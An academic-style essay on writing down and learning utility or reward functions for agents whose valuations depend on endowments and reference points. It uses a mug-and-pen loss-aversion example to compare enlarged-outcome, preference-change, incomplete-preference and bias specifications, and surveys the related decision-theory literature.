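# Specifying utilities for learned agents whose valuations depend on history and reference points

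## The question, the basic terms and a two-object example

Economists and designers of artificial agents usually describe what a decision-maker wants with a utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Such a function makes sense only if the decision-maker has a ranking of outcomes, and people sometimes choose as though they had none. Suppose an agent owns a mug and refuses to trade it for a pen. Suppose also that if the same agent had started with the pen, it would have refused to trade it for the mug. The two cases differ only in which object the agent owned at the start.

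Since the late 1980s, experimenters have found that many people behave this way with real mugs. The behavior has several possible interpretations. The agent may care about how it got an object as well as about the object itself. Its preferences may change when it acquires something. It may have no preference between the mug and the pen, and keep what it has because it has no reason to trade. Or it may be making a mistake. An engineer who has to write down the agent's utility function, or a program that has to learn it from the agent's choices, must pick one of these interpretations, and the choice can affect what should be done on the agent's behalf.

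### Preference, ranking and choice

A preference is a comparative evaluation that belongs to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) builds the subject on a single relation, X ≽ Y, which means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X. If both hold, it is indifferent. Two conditions on this relation do most of the work:

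- Completeness: for every pair of options, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

A ranking must meet both conditions to have a full utility function, one where u(X) > u(Y) exactly when the agent strictly prefers X to Y. If the ranking has gaps, we can still assign numbers consistent with every preference the agent has, but those numbers will also order pairs that the agent never ordered.

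A gap differs from indifference. An indifferent agent will take whichever option is slightly improved. Mandler points out in *Economics without Preferences* that when an agent cannot compare two options, improving one need not make it better than the other.

The rationality postulate requires that all of an agent's choices come from one complete, transitive and stable ranking of outcomes. Stability is a separate requirement from completeness and transitivity. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli describe stability as the traditional assumption of decision theory and argue against it, partly by pointing out that a child who wanted to be a firefighter may grow up to prefer accountancy.

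The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) connects the postulate to observed behaviour. If an agent chooses X from a set that also contains Y, it must never choose Y and reject X from any set that contains both. The mug-and-pen agent breaks this rule because it chooses differently from the same set, {mug, pen}. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, restate the rule to cover such cases. They describe a choice problem as a pair (S, x), where S is the set of options and x is what the agent already has, with a special symbol in place of x when it has nothing. They apply WARP only among problems with the same x. The mug-and-pen agent passes this weaker test, which doesn't constrain choices across different starting points.

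### Endowments, reference points and losses

An agent's endowment is what it already holds when it chooses. A reference point is the level from which outcomes count as gains or losses. The endowment is one candidate, but Dean (2022), in *Reference Point Effects*, also lists what a person gets by doing nothing and what a person expects. These can differ. Someone who owns a mug but expects to lose it tonight has two possible reference points. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, recount that the economist Harry Markowitz suggested in 1952 that people value gains and losses relative to their present wealth rather than final positions. Kahneman and Tversky built on that suggestion in prospect theory, their 1979 account of risky choice, and in 1984 they called changes of wealth the "effective carriers of subjective value" (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984). Tversky and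 Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, extended the idea to choices without risk. Their central assumption is loss aversion, which means that a loss affects preference more than an equal gain. The symbol λ stands for the weight on losses divided by the weight on gains.

Loss aversion can show up as a gap between two prices. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most an agent would give to get a good, and willingness to accept (WTA) is the least it would take to part with it. The endowment effect is a WTA above the WTP. O'Donoghue and Sprenger retell the anecdote that the economist Richard Thaler used when he named the effect in 1980. A Mr. R bought wine in the late 1950s for about $5 a bottle. Some years later he refused to sell it for $100 a bottle, though he had never paid more than $35 for any bottle. Owning the wine made him richer, and richer people will pay more for things,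 but hardly enough to explain a gap this large.

Status quo bias, unlike the endowment effect, means choosing an option more often because it is the current or default one. The two often occur together, and many writers treat them as one. Masatlioglu and Ok show that they are separable with a model in which agents lean towards what they have but need not ask more for a good than they would pay for it. The refused swaps show status quo bias, and only asking the agent for prices would reveal whether there is also an endowment effect.

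### Reward functions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by pursuing reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and uses its policy to choose an action, and the environment moves it to a new state. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences over behaviour to which the whole reward function refers.

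An agent's history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far, and a Markov reward depends only on the latest transition in it. This is enough if the agent's reference point is whatever it held a moment ago, because the reward can assign different numbers to the step from mug to pen and the step from pen to mug. If the reference point is what the agent held last week, a state that records only the present holding is not enough, and the designer has to add last week's holding to it. This is called state augmentation.

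### The mug and the pen in numbers

In this example, the mug has a plain value of $5 and the pen a plain value of $6. Gains have a weight of 1 and losses a weight of 2, so λ = 2. We assume no loss aversion over money, so a dollar paid weighs as much as a dollar received. This assumption simplifies the arithmetic and has some support. O'Donoghue and Sprenger report that in early experiments, people choosing between a mug and cash valued the mug only slightly above what buyers would pay, which researchers took as a sign that there might be no loss aversion over money.

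Suppose an agent values a mug at 5 and a pen at 6, and counts losses double. If it owns the mug, swapping for the pen scores 6 − 10 = −4. If it owns the pen, swapping for the mug scores 5 − 12 = −7. Keeping what it has scores 0, so it refuses both swaps. If it owns neither and can choose one, it takes the pen, which it values more. Its willingness to pay (WTP) for the mug is 5, and its willingness to accept (WTA) is 10. For the pen, its WTP is 6 and its WTA is 12.

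An agent that was indifferent between the mug and the pen could also refuse both swaps, but adding cash to the offers rules out this explanation. The mug owner still refuses the pen plus $3, and the pen owner still refuses the mug plus $6, because each swap scores −1. If one fixed function u over final objects, with cash added at face value, explained both refusals, then u(mug) would be greater than u(pen) + 3, and u(pen) would be greater than u(mug) + 6. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 9, which is impossible.

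In this example, the agent's utility comes only from gains and losses. The economists Kőszegi and Rabin use a model in which the agent also gets ordinary utility from what it ends up with, and a parameter η sets the weight of gains and losses relative to that ordinary utility. O'Donoghue and Sprenger calculate that a mug owner in such a model takes the pen only if the pen is worth at least (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η) times as much as the mug. With η = 1, λ must be 3 to produce the ratio of 2 used here, so a λ estimated under one model cannot be compared directly with a λ estimated under the other.

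### Four ways to write this agent down

The enlarged-outcome specification uses one fixed utility function but describes outcomes in more detail, so "pen" becomes "pen, having started with the mug". The refusals no longer conflict because they concern different outcomes, though some philosophers object that such detailed descriptions would let any behaviour count as rational. The table gives two such functions.

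| Started with | Ends with mug, changes only | Ends with pen, changes only | Ends with mug, plain value added | Ends with pen, plain value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Mug | 0 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| Pen | −7 | 0 | −1 | 6 |

The "changes only" columns repeat the sums above and follow Tversky and Kahneman's 1991 model, which has no ordinary utility for the final object. The "plain value added" columns take the plain value of the object the agent ends up with and subtract that of any object it gave up. The gap between mug and pen is the same under both functions: 1 in the first row, 4 in the second and 7 in the third. The two functions therefore lead to the same choices from every endowment.

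Under the preference-change specification, the outcomes are still just the mug and the pen, but the utility function changes with what the agent owns. An agent that owns neither assigns utility 5 to the mug and 6 to the pen. Owning the mug raises the mug's utility to 10, and owning the pen raises the pen's to 12, while the other object's utility stays the same. Each owner is an ordinary utility maximiser that prefers what it has, by 4 for the mug and 7 for the pen. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, observes that this amounts to treating one person with different endowments as a set of distinct agents, which makes many properties of preferences empirically untestable and leaves no way to say whether a decision makes the person better or worse off.

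Mandler's own alternative is the incomplete-preference specification. The agent has one unchanging ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked, and it moves only to something it definitely prefers. One way to get the example's numbers is to give the agent two valuations at once, one with the mug at $10 and the pen at $6, the other with the mug at $5 and the pen at $12, and have it trade only when it gains on both. Because of the first valuation, it won't swap the mug for the pen for less than an extra $4. Because of the second, it won't swap the pen for the mug for less than an extra $7. The two valuations also give the example's prices, since the agent will buy the mug for anything under $5 and sell it for anything over $10. Between those prices, it cannot rank the mug against the money. Mandler describes such ranges of valuation as normal for people comparing unlike goods, and regards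 keeping the status quo as the obvious way to protect one's interests when no comparison is available.

This account is less able to explain the choices of the agent that owns nothing. It leaves the mug and pen unranked, so the agent may take either. If the agent takes the pen every time, the specification needs an extra tie-breaking rule to explain why. The account also cannot be translated exactly into a reward function. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that a single scalar reward can encode only goals under which every pair of options can be compared.

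The bias specification takes the plain values, mug 5 and pen 6, as the agent's real utility and treats the doubling of losses as an error. Then the pen owner decides correctly but exaggerates the loss of the pen, and the mug owner forgoes a dollar's worth of value. Calling the doubling an error needs an argument, however. In *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, Nebel (2015) contends that a preference for the status quo is fully rational in some cases, and that it cannot plausibly be called irrational under theories that make rationality depend on the agent's own attitudes.

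### What to hand over, and what a choice of endowment is worth

All four specifications yield the two refusals. In a second version of the example, an assistant chooses whether the agent starts with the mug or the pen. The agent cannot swap afterwards, but it may pay beforehand to have one instead of the other.

If the bias specification is right, the assistant should hand over the pen. The agent has no possessions yet to bias its judgement, and in that state it would pay up to $1 to get the pen instead of the mug. Under incomplete preferences, the assistant may hand over either object. If the agent is told it will get the mug, it won't pay to switch to the pen, because paying to switch would be worse according to one of its two valuations. If it is told it will get the pen, it won't pay to switch to the mug either.

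The enlarged-outcome specification gives no single answer. With plain value added, waking up with the pen scores 6 and waking up with the mug scores 5, so the pen is the better gift and worth $1 extra. With changes only, both score 0 and the agent would pay nothing. Adding 2 to every entry in the mug row of the right-hand columns would make the mug the better gift without altering any choice the agent makes once it has an endowment, because those choices don't show how the rows compare. The "changes only" function also scores receiving the pen from a start of nothing at 6 and already owning it at 0, so an assistant that maximised this function would try to keep the agent's reference point low in order to give it more gains.

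When an agent's preferences change, the answer depends on which preferences count. The agent with nothing in hand prefers the pen by $1, but after receiving either gift it will approve of the one it got. Suppose it already owns the mug, and the assistant could replace the mug with the pen overnight and change the agent's preferences to match. Under its present utility function, this is a drop from $10 to $6, so it would pay up to $4 to prevent the change, even though it would be content in the morning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises the same question about which preferences an AI system should serve when people's preferences shift over time. The family of functions doesn't settle this, so the designer has to decide.

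### Learning the values from choices

A program that learns utilities must infer them from the agent's behaviour. Suppose it ignores endowments and fits the Bradley–Terry model, a common choice in reward learning, in which the probability of picking A over B rises with the difference between their values. If half the records come from days that began with the mug and half from days that began with the pen, the agent will have kept each object equally often. The best fit then gives the mug and pen equal value and implies that the agent chooses between them at random, even though it always keeps the object it started with. If most of the records come from mug days, the fitted model will give the mug a higher value than the pen.

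The program could recover the gaps of 4 and 7 if the data recorded the endowment and included some offers with cash. It still could not determine which specification to use, because all four produce those gaps, so the modeller has to settle part of the question beforehand. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, warn that a method which assumes perfect maximisation may mistake an agent's errors for its preferences, and they estimate both together. They treat any tendency to repeat earlier actions as an imperfection in decision-making rather than as part of the utility function, which is close to adopting the bias specification for that tendency.

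If the agent paid $1 to have the pen as its endowment, that would be evidence against incomplete preferences and the "changes only" function. It would not separate preference change from bias, because those two specifications can agree on every choice. Simplicity is not a safe guide either, as the title of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) states. But if the agent is holding a mug, an assistant should leave it alone under the preference-change specification and find a way to get it the pen under the bias specification.

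## Philosophical arguments: describing the outcome more finely or letting the preference change

The enlarged-outcome and preference-change specifications both fit the mug-and-pen agent's refusals, so economists and philosophers have had to argue for one or the other on other grounds. Some hold that an apparent change of taste nearly always has another explanation. Their critics accept that people come to want different things, and object that anyone can defend a fixed ranking by dividing outcomes more and more finely, until no behaviour could count against it.

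### Stable tastes with changing skills, prices and information

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) gave the boldest defence of fixed preferences in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people, and that economists who see behaviour change should look for a change in prices or incomes. They conceded that nobody could prove this directly, but argued that it gives better explanations. Tastes can shift in any direction and by any amount, so an appeal to changed taste ends the enquiry, whereas the theory of demand limits the effects a price change can have.

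The method depends on separating the goods people buy from the things they ultimately want, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. A household makes commodities out of goods, time and skill. Music appreciation, for example, is a function M(t, S) of the hours t spent listening and the listener's stock of musical skill S, and past listening adds to S. The "shadow price" of an extra unit of appreciation is w/MP − A, where w is the wage given up per hour, MP is the appreciation an extra hour yields, and A is the value of the future time that today's listening will save. This price tends to fall as skill grows, so the listener consumes more music appreciation even though their taste for it has not changed.

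Heroin has the opposite effect. The commodity is euphoria, and each use reduces the user's capacity to produce it later, so its shadow price rises and the user gets less of it. If the user's demand for euphoria responds little to price, heroin use grows even while euphoria declines. Stigler and Becker conclude that insensitivity to price causes the addiction, rather than resulting from it. They treat advertising as information, true or false, that makes a product seem to yield more of some commodity per unit. They argue that people follow fashion to gain social distinction, which is scarce, so one person's gain forces others to spend more to keep up. They explain habits as a way to avoid gathering information and deciding again.

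Stigler and Becker did not discuss the endowment effect, but their method extends to it easily. Suppose that drinking comfort is worth $5 a unit to the agent, and that an unfamiliar mug gives one unit while a familiar mug gives two. The mug's value then rises from $5 to $10 as the agent gets used to it. Writing comfort could likewise raise the pen's value from $6 to $12. These are the same values as in the preference-change specification, but here the agent's tastes have not changed. If this explanation is right, the extra value should build up with use, and an identical replacement mug should be worth nearly as much as the original. It is therefore hard to explain in this way why someone would refuse to trade a mug received five minutes ago, since the extra value has had little time to build up.

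Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, point out that the fixed-taste approach is not more general, because a model with changing preferences includes fixed preferences as a special case. It is only sometimes simpler. To keep an addict's tastes constant, a theorist has to introduce euphoria, a stock of euphoric capacity and an inelastic demand, and Richard Bradley has replied to Stigler and Becker that such suppositions may be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Heroin is also an awkward example for the approach because it acts on the nervous system, and if preferences are states of that system, it would be surprising if the drug left them unchanged. Strohmaier and Messerli still think the strategy is worth trying first, since a theorist who too readily assumes new tastes could easily have missed the role of social distinction in fashion.

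### Bradley's three models

*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) compares three answers to the question of how much of an agent has to change before its preferences do. Each answer lets more vary than the one before.

| Model | What may change | What stays fixed | Cases it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | Prior beliefs and fundamental desires | Shifts of belief without a definite new fact; new tastes |
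| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | Fundamental desires | New tastes |
| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | How the agent judges other matters, given each possibility that the change concerns | Gaining or losing a preference; discovering a new option |

If a mug is worth $8 to the agent when handmade and $3 otherwise, and the agent thinks there is a 0.4 probability that it is handmade, the mug is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = $5. In the classical model, the agent learns for certain that the mug is handmade, and its value rises to $8. In the Jeffrey model, the agent might only see the mug in poor light and raise the probability to 0.7, which makes the mug worth $6.50. Neither model can raise the value to $10, because a weighted average of $8 and $3 can't exceed $8. The owner's valuation in the running example therefore requires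 either some further fact about the mug that the agent cares about, or a change in what handmade and ordinary mugs are worth to the agent. Generalised conditioning allows those values to change. If ownership adds $5 to both, the mug is worth $10 with no change in belief.

Generalised conditioning still assumes that the agent has a definite value for everything under consideration. Bradley's later work instead represents an undecided agent as a group of "avatars" with different valuations, and the agent prefers one thing to another only when all its avatars do. The mug owner with incomplete preferences has two avatars, one for each of its valuations. An agent loses an avatar when it makes up its mind. So if owning a mug for long enough leads the agent to settle on the valuation that favours the mug, the incomplete-preference specification can turn into a preference-change specification.

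### Where the history goes in Savage's theory and in Jeffrey's

The pressure to redescribe outcomes comes partly from the formal theory that most economists use, Leonard Savage's decision theory (1954), which separates acts, states of the world and consequences. An act produces a consequence in each state, and its expected utility is the average of those consequences' utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states. As Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, the desirability of a consequence must not depend on the state in which it occurs. It also must not depend on the act that leads to it. If "having a mug" is a consequence, it has the same utility whether the agent kept the mug or acquired it. To represent an agent that cares about the difference, a modeller must treat "keeping my mug" and "acquiring a mug"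 as two consequences.

Describing outcomes more finely creates a problem in Savage's theory. The theory requires the agent to have preferences about constant acts, which lead to the same consequence in every state. One of these acts would have the agent "keeping my mug" even in a state where it never had one.

Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids the forced redescription by dropping the three categories. The agent has beliefs and desires about propositions, and the value of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true:

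Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

In the "plain value added" figures from the table in the previous section, ending with the mug is worth 5 to an agent that started with the mug and −1 to one that started with the pen. If these two starts are equally likely given that the agent ends with the mug, "I end with the mug" is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2. The coarse proposition and the two finer ones all have values, and the formula makes the coarse value the probability-weighted average of the finer ones. But the theory doesn't determine which proposition the agent had in mind when it chose. Mamou argues that an agent whose choices look inconsistent can still answer that it was judging one of the finer propositions all along, so moving to Jeffrey's framework does not settle whether the agent is rational.

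### Broome's argument

If redescription is allowed at all, it is hard to see where it should stop. The philosopher John Broome uses this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) to argue against a position he calls moderate Humeanism. A moderate Humean holds that preferences are irrational only when they fail to cohere with one another or rest on false beliefs, never in themselves. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice finds cities boring and mountains frightening, but thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. Mamou reconstructs the argument as follows.

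1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences go round in a circle, yet his explanation makes them seem rational.
3. The circle disappears if "home" is really two outcomes. Maurice ranks home-instead-of-Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home-instead-of-mountaineering.
4. The same device removes any circle whatever. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we put "A when the alternative is B" at the top and "A when the alternative is C" at the bottom. With unlimited splitting, transitivity rules out nothing.
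5. Some rule must therefore limit the splitting. Either two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, or we may split as we please but the agent must be indifferent wherever no such difference exists.
6. Both rules condemn some preferences taken singly, which a moderate Humean cannot accept.
7. The moderate Humean must then allow every pattern of preference, or stop being a Humean.

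The mug-and-pen agent violates WARP rather than transitivity, but describing the outcomes more finely repairs the violation in the same way and carries the same danger. Reference points carry a similar risk, because a theorist who is free to choose them after the fact can fit any record of choices. Under Broome's rules, "keeping my mug" and "acquiring a mug" are different outcomes if and only if the difference between them could justify a preference. It plausibly could if the mug was a present from the agent's daughter. The case is much weaker if a stranger handed it over ten minutes ago from a box of identical mugs. The two descriptions may then name one outcome, in which case the theorist can't use the enlarged-outcome specification to excuse the refusals.

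The rule is hard to apply. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) imagines a Maurice who would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed home, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to the mountains. To decide whether feeling silly justifies counting "home" as two different outcomes, we would have to know whether it is rational to care about the feeling, and that is what the rule was supposed to tell us. The mug raises the same difficulty, because a loss-averse owner may feel a real pang on handing it over. If the pang counts, then so does every feeling of loss, and the rule excludes very little. If it doesn't, the owner can fairly ask why a theory of rational choice should ignore something unpleasant that will in fact happen.

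James Dreier proposed keeping the Humean position by counting Maurice's preferences as rational only if they remain transitive when we include comparisons he can imagine but never face, such as home-instead-of-Rome against mountaineering. Mamou answers with a character who makes the same circle of choices because turning down home for a trip to Rome makes her homesick. Her reason is as good as Maurice's, but she need not have the imagined preference that Dreier requires. Filipović objects with the case of Herb, an investor who wants only a high return, but hates buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes buying them when the alternative is Renault. Herb could have all the imagined preferences Dreier requires, and his choices would look no more sensible.

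Dreier's idea applies better to preferences that depend on history than to Maurice's case. Nobody can choose home-instead-of-Rome when the only alternative is a mountain, but an agent can choose in advance whether to start the week with a mug or be offered one at the end. Some comparisons between keeping and acquiring are therefore real choices if someone offers them early enough.

### Leaving the description to someone else, or refusing to split

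Mamou rejects step 6. On this view, decision theory starts from a description of the problem and assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about. In a textbook bet on coloured balls, for example, if the agent liked red balls for their own sake, the prizes would have to include the colour. Maurice may offer either the three-outcome description or the four-outcome one as complete, but not both, and he is inconsistent only under the first. Choosing between them belongs to a separate theory of representation, so the moderate Humean, who makes claims only about preferences over outcomes already described, does not have to retract any of those claims.

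For the mug, this means that someone must declare whether prior ownership matters to the agent before anyone judges its choices. This requirement is useful to a designer because it prevents adding "mine" to the description only when the data turn out badly. But it does not exclude much. As Filipović points out, Herb does care which shares stand next to Fiat, so a description containing everything he cares about will make his preferences transitive too. Excluding more would require the separate theory that Mamou calls for but does not supply. I accept Filipović's objection, but declaring in advance what matters to the agent is still useful.

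Filipović would rather not describe outcomes more finely. Outcomes should be things that an agent can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was on offer, so Maurice has three options and his preferences are intransitive. If they also seem reasonable, transitivity is not a universal requirement of rationality, and different rules suit different settings. For example, an agent that takes the first acceptable option can have intransitive preferences without trading in circles. On this view, the axioms again restrict something people can observe, but they no longer hold everywhere. Filipović leaves open which settings call for which rules.

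This proposal allows outcomes to include history. Filipović accepts that $100 stolen differs from $100 received as a gift, because the difference holds whatever the alternatives are. By that standard, "the mug I owned this morning" is a legitimate outcome, but not "the mug I kept when I could have had a pen". The distinction is less clear than it looks, though, because an outcome that includes the agent's own past is only partly something the agent can exchange. If I sell my mug, the buyer gets the object but not the fact of having owned it this morning.

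### Preferences that really change

We can instead leave the outcomes as described and say that the preference changed. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, the preference changes because the agent's beliefs do. Someone who learns that the left-hand lottery ticket has won will start to prefer it, but only because they already wanted a winning ticket. The second is a change in a fundamental preference, one that isn't justified by another preference together with the agent's beliefs. In their example, an outgoing person loses the taste for company after receiving a letter about the death of a loved one. The letter contains information, but none of it is a reason to think parties are less enjoyable than before.

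Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, offer a mechanism for changes of this sort. They represent each option by its properties, only some of which move the agent at a given time, and Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, explain how preferences shift as new properties become salient. A fixed ranking of sets of properties does the rest. For the mug and the pen, three properties are enough: holding coffee, writing, and already belonging to the agent. Let the ranking, from the top, be

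{writes, mine} ≻ {holds coffee, mine} ≻ {writes} ≻ {holds coffee}.

When ownership motivates the agent, it refuses both swaps. When the agent is not considering ownership, it takes the pen whichever object it started with. The model therefore has elements of both positions, since preferences over mug and pen change while the ranking of property sets stays the same. Strohmaier and Messerli conclude that the change is not fundamental, because it derives from the fixed ranking. They also note that the model cannot account for some changes. If a student ranks every property set that includes a lot of mathematics below the empty set, the student can never become keen on mathematics unless the ranking itself changes, whichever properties the student considers.

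Strohmaier and Messerli's own proposal adds commitment, a quantity that utility functions leave out. Commitment is how firmly an agent holds a preference, as opposed to how strong the preference is. An experience changes an agent's preferences only if its intensity exceeds the sum of the commitments it would override. For example, two medical students prefer medicine to physics equally strongly, and both see a patient die. One switches to physics and the other stays. If the patient's death has an intensity of 7, the student who switches had a commitment below 7 and the one who stays had a higher one.

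This makes fundamental change seem an odd explanation for how people value ordinary mugs. The owner in the running example prefers the mug by $4 and would come to prefer the pen by $7 after a mere change of possession. For that to happen, the owner's commitment would have to be close to zero. Strohmaier and Messerli worry that agents whose important preferences give way at every paper cut could never finish a long project. Changing preferences this easily is probably harmless for mugs and pens, but a designer who also used the preference-change specification for careers or loyalties would be building a much stranger agent.

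### Asking the agent in advance

One way to tell the two readings apart may be to let the agent choose early. An agent with one utility function over whole histories judges a history the same way before and after it happens, so it should endorse its later choices in advance. An agent that expects its preferences to change may disapprove of what it will do and want to bind itself.

The running example gives definite predictions. The agent owns nothing on Monday, will receive the mug on Tuesday, and will get an offer on Wednesday to swap the mug for the pen. On Monday, it can sign an agreement that forces the swap.

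- Under the preference-change specification, the agent values the mug at 5 and the pen at 6 on Monday, and foresees refusing the pen once it owns the mug. It will pay up to $1 for the agreement.
- Under the enlarged-outcome specification with plain value added, keeping the mug is worth 5 and giving it up for the pen is worth 1, on Monday as on Wednesday. The agent will pay up to $4 to avoid the agreement.
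- Under incomplete preferences, one valuation favours keeping the mug and the other favours the swap, so the agent will pay for neither.

The first two predictions depend on assumptions that the specifications do not include. The second assumes that the reference point is what the agent holds when the offer comes. If the reference point is instead what the agent expects to end up with, an agent that signs on Monday never counts on keeping the mug and so never feels its loss. Signing and ending with the pen is worth 6, not signing and keeping the mug is worth 5, and not signing but swapping anyway is worth 1. With this one fixed function over histories, the agent will pay up to $1 for the agreement but still refuse to swap on Wednesday if it didn't sign, just as the preference-change agent does. We could forbid the distinction between a swap agreed in advance and a swap accepted on the day,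 but then we again face Broome's problem of deciding which distinctions to allow.

The test can also fail in the other direction, by making an agent whose preferences change look like one with fixed preferences over histories. This can happen when the agent expects to change and is content to let its later preferences count. If it gives Monday's and Wednesday's valuations equal weight, the mug averages $7.50 and the pen $6, so it will pay up to $1.50 to avoid the agreement.

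In cases of addiction, caution can easily be mistaken for a conflict between earlier and later selves. In Stigler and Becker's model, a user who accurately foresees the harm and takes heroin anyway would be worse off if someone prevented it, as the test predicts for fixed tastes. But the same foresight may lead another person with fixed tastes never to start. Someone who throws away the first dose for that reason looks much like someone trying to stop their future addicted self from using. A person may also want protection from future advertising because they expect it to mislead them, which doesn't require a change of taste either.

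An agent also cannot evaluate some experiences beforehand. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that becoming a parent is one of them, because people cannot know what it will be like for them and it may change what they care about most. An agent in that position can sign or refuse, but we can learn little from its decision about how it ranks the histories. With mugs, the main obstacle is instead that an agent may fail to foresee how ownership will change its valuation. It then has no reason to want binding, even if its preferences are about to change.

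### What argument alone can settle

A fixed utility function that fits an agent's choices is no evidence that the agent's preferences are fixed, because some such function fits any agent's choices if outcomes can be split without restriction. Narrowing the choice of functions requires judging which differences between outcomes matter, and the consistency axioms do not determine which ones do.

Why a particular owner values the mug at $10 is a factual question, and one way to investigate it is to take the mug away. If the owner values it more because they learned it was handmade, the higher valuation should persist, since they still know this. If they became skilled at using it, they should value an identical mug nearly as much. If they value it more because they think of it as theirs, the valuation should drop once they think of the mug as gone. A fundamental change in the owner's tastes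 may or may not last, depending on how the loss itself affects them.

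## Theorems on choice from a given endowment, and whether such an agent can be exploited

A theorist can work out the rules an owner's choices follow without explaining why the owner values the mug at $10. One compromise keeps the rationality postulate for all choices made from the same endowment and drops it across endowments. On its own, this is too weak, because it allows an agent that always trades the mug for the pen and the pen for the mug. Theorists therefore add conditions linking choices across endowments, and these conditions largely determine whether a trader could take the agent's money.

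### One utility function and a set of acceptable moves

Masatlioglu and Ok write c(S, x) for the options an agent might choose from the menu S when it holds x, and c(S, ◇) for those it might choose when it holds nothing. In their three main axioms, σ stands for either an endowment or ◇.

- WARP for a fixed endowment: if T is a smaller menu inside S and still contains something the agent might choose from S, then c(T, σ) = c(S, σ) ∩ T. Shrinking the menu makes no difference as long as a chosen option survives.
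- Weak status quo bias: if y ∈ c({x, y}, x), then y ∈ c({x, y}, ◇), and if y ∈ c({x, y}, ◇), then y ∈ c({x, y}, y). An agent willing to leave x for y would also take y if it held neither, and an agent willing to take y when it held neither would keep y if it owned it.
- Status quo irrelevance: suppose that an agent holding x never insists on x alone, whichever of the other options in S we offer alongside it. Suppose also that {y} = c({x, y}, ◇) for some y in S. Then c(S, x) = c(S, ◇), so an endowment this poor has no influence.

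The contrary agent breaks the second axiom. It would trade the mug for the pen, so the axiom requires it to choose the pen when it owns neither and to keep the pen once it owns it.

To illustrate status quo irrelevance, Masatlioglu and Ok imagine someone who is offered a job in Boston and one in San Diego, and who will be homeless if she declines both. Homelessness is her default, but it shouldn't affect which job she takes. They admit that the axiom is less convincing for someone who already works in New York and would leave for either job, because her present job might change how Boston compares with San Diego. They cite an experiment in which 75% to 85% of subjects, depending on the treatment, satisfied the axiom.

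An agent satisfies all three axioms, plus a continuity condition that matters only when there are infinitely many options, if and only if we can describe it by one utility function U and a set Q(x) for each endowment x:

c(S, ◇) = the options in S with the highest U

c(S, x) = the options in S ∩ Q(x) with the highest U

Q(x) contains the options that are appealing from x. The endowment only removes options from consideration and never changes an option's utility. If Q(x) contains only x, the agent always keeps x, and if Q(x) contains every option, the agent is an ordinary utility maximiser. For the mug-and-pen agent, U is the plain value, 5 for the mug and 6 for the pen, with cash added at face value. The pen is in Q(mug) only if it comes with at least $4, and the mug is in Q(pen) only if it comes with at least $7.

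This reproduces all the agent's swaps, but not its loss-averse choices from larger menus. Suppose the mug owner may keep the mug, keep it and receive $1, or exchange it for the pen and $4.50. Counting losses double, these score 0, 1 and 10.5 − 10 = 0.5, so the loss-averse agent takes the dollar. In Masatlioglu and Ok's model, both offers appeal to the mug owner, so the agent compares their plain values of $6 and $10.50 and makes the exchange. The loss-averse agent violates status quo irrelevance, because its endowment still affects how it ranks two alternatives that are both better than the endowment. Distinguishing the two models therefore requires choices from menus of three or more alternatives.

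### Better on every criterion

The weak model places almost no restriction on how Q(x) relates to Q(y). An agent holding a pencil might find the mug appealing and the pen unappealing, yet find the pen appealing once it holds the mug. Offered both, it would take the mug and then swap it for the pen. Masatlioglu and Ok exclude this with a stronger axiom, in two parts:

- If y ∈ c({x, y}, x), then {y} = c({x, y}, ◇).
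- If y ∈ c(S, x), then {y} = c(S, y), for any menu S that contains both.

If an agent that owns x gives it up for y, then y must be its only choice from the same menu once it owns y. The pencil owner violates this condition because it chose the mug from the three objects and then would not keep it.

Under the stronger axiom, appeal becomes transitive. If y is appealing from x and z is appealing from y, then z is appealing from x. Masatlioglu and Ok prove that, with finitely many options, the agent then behaves as if it had a list of criteria u₁, …, uₖ. With no endowment, it maximises their sum. With endowment x, it considers only options that score at least as well as x on every criterion, and picks the one with the highest sum.

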